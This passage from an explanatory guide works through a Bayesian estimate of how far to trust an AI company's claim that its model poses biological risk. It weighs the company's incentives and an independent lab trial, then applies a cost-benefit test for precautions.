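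2. Choose a starting probability before considering who is speaking. This example again uses 30%.
3. Estimate how readily the company would make the claim if it were false. Anthropic has applied safeguards when it could not rule a danger out, so suppose it would do so with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false. The probability rises only to 37%. A reader who thinks that the fear of losing biology customers makes Anthropic reluctant might replace 0.7 with 0.4, which gives 50%.
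4. Look for evidence that the company did not produce. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the main result was roughly three times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the success rate. That would lower 37% to about 16%. Their later analysis of all five tasks fits both possibilities about equally well and would leave the figure at 37%. The trial used models from 2025, so the probability for Opus 5.5 could be higher.
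5. Decide separately what to do. A precaution is worth its cost if the cost is less than the probability of the danger multiplied by the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a precaution would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth up to $1.6 billion at 16% and $3.7 billion at 37%. A precaution that costs $100 million passes at either figure, so a reader can support it without first settling how far to trust Anthropic.
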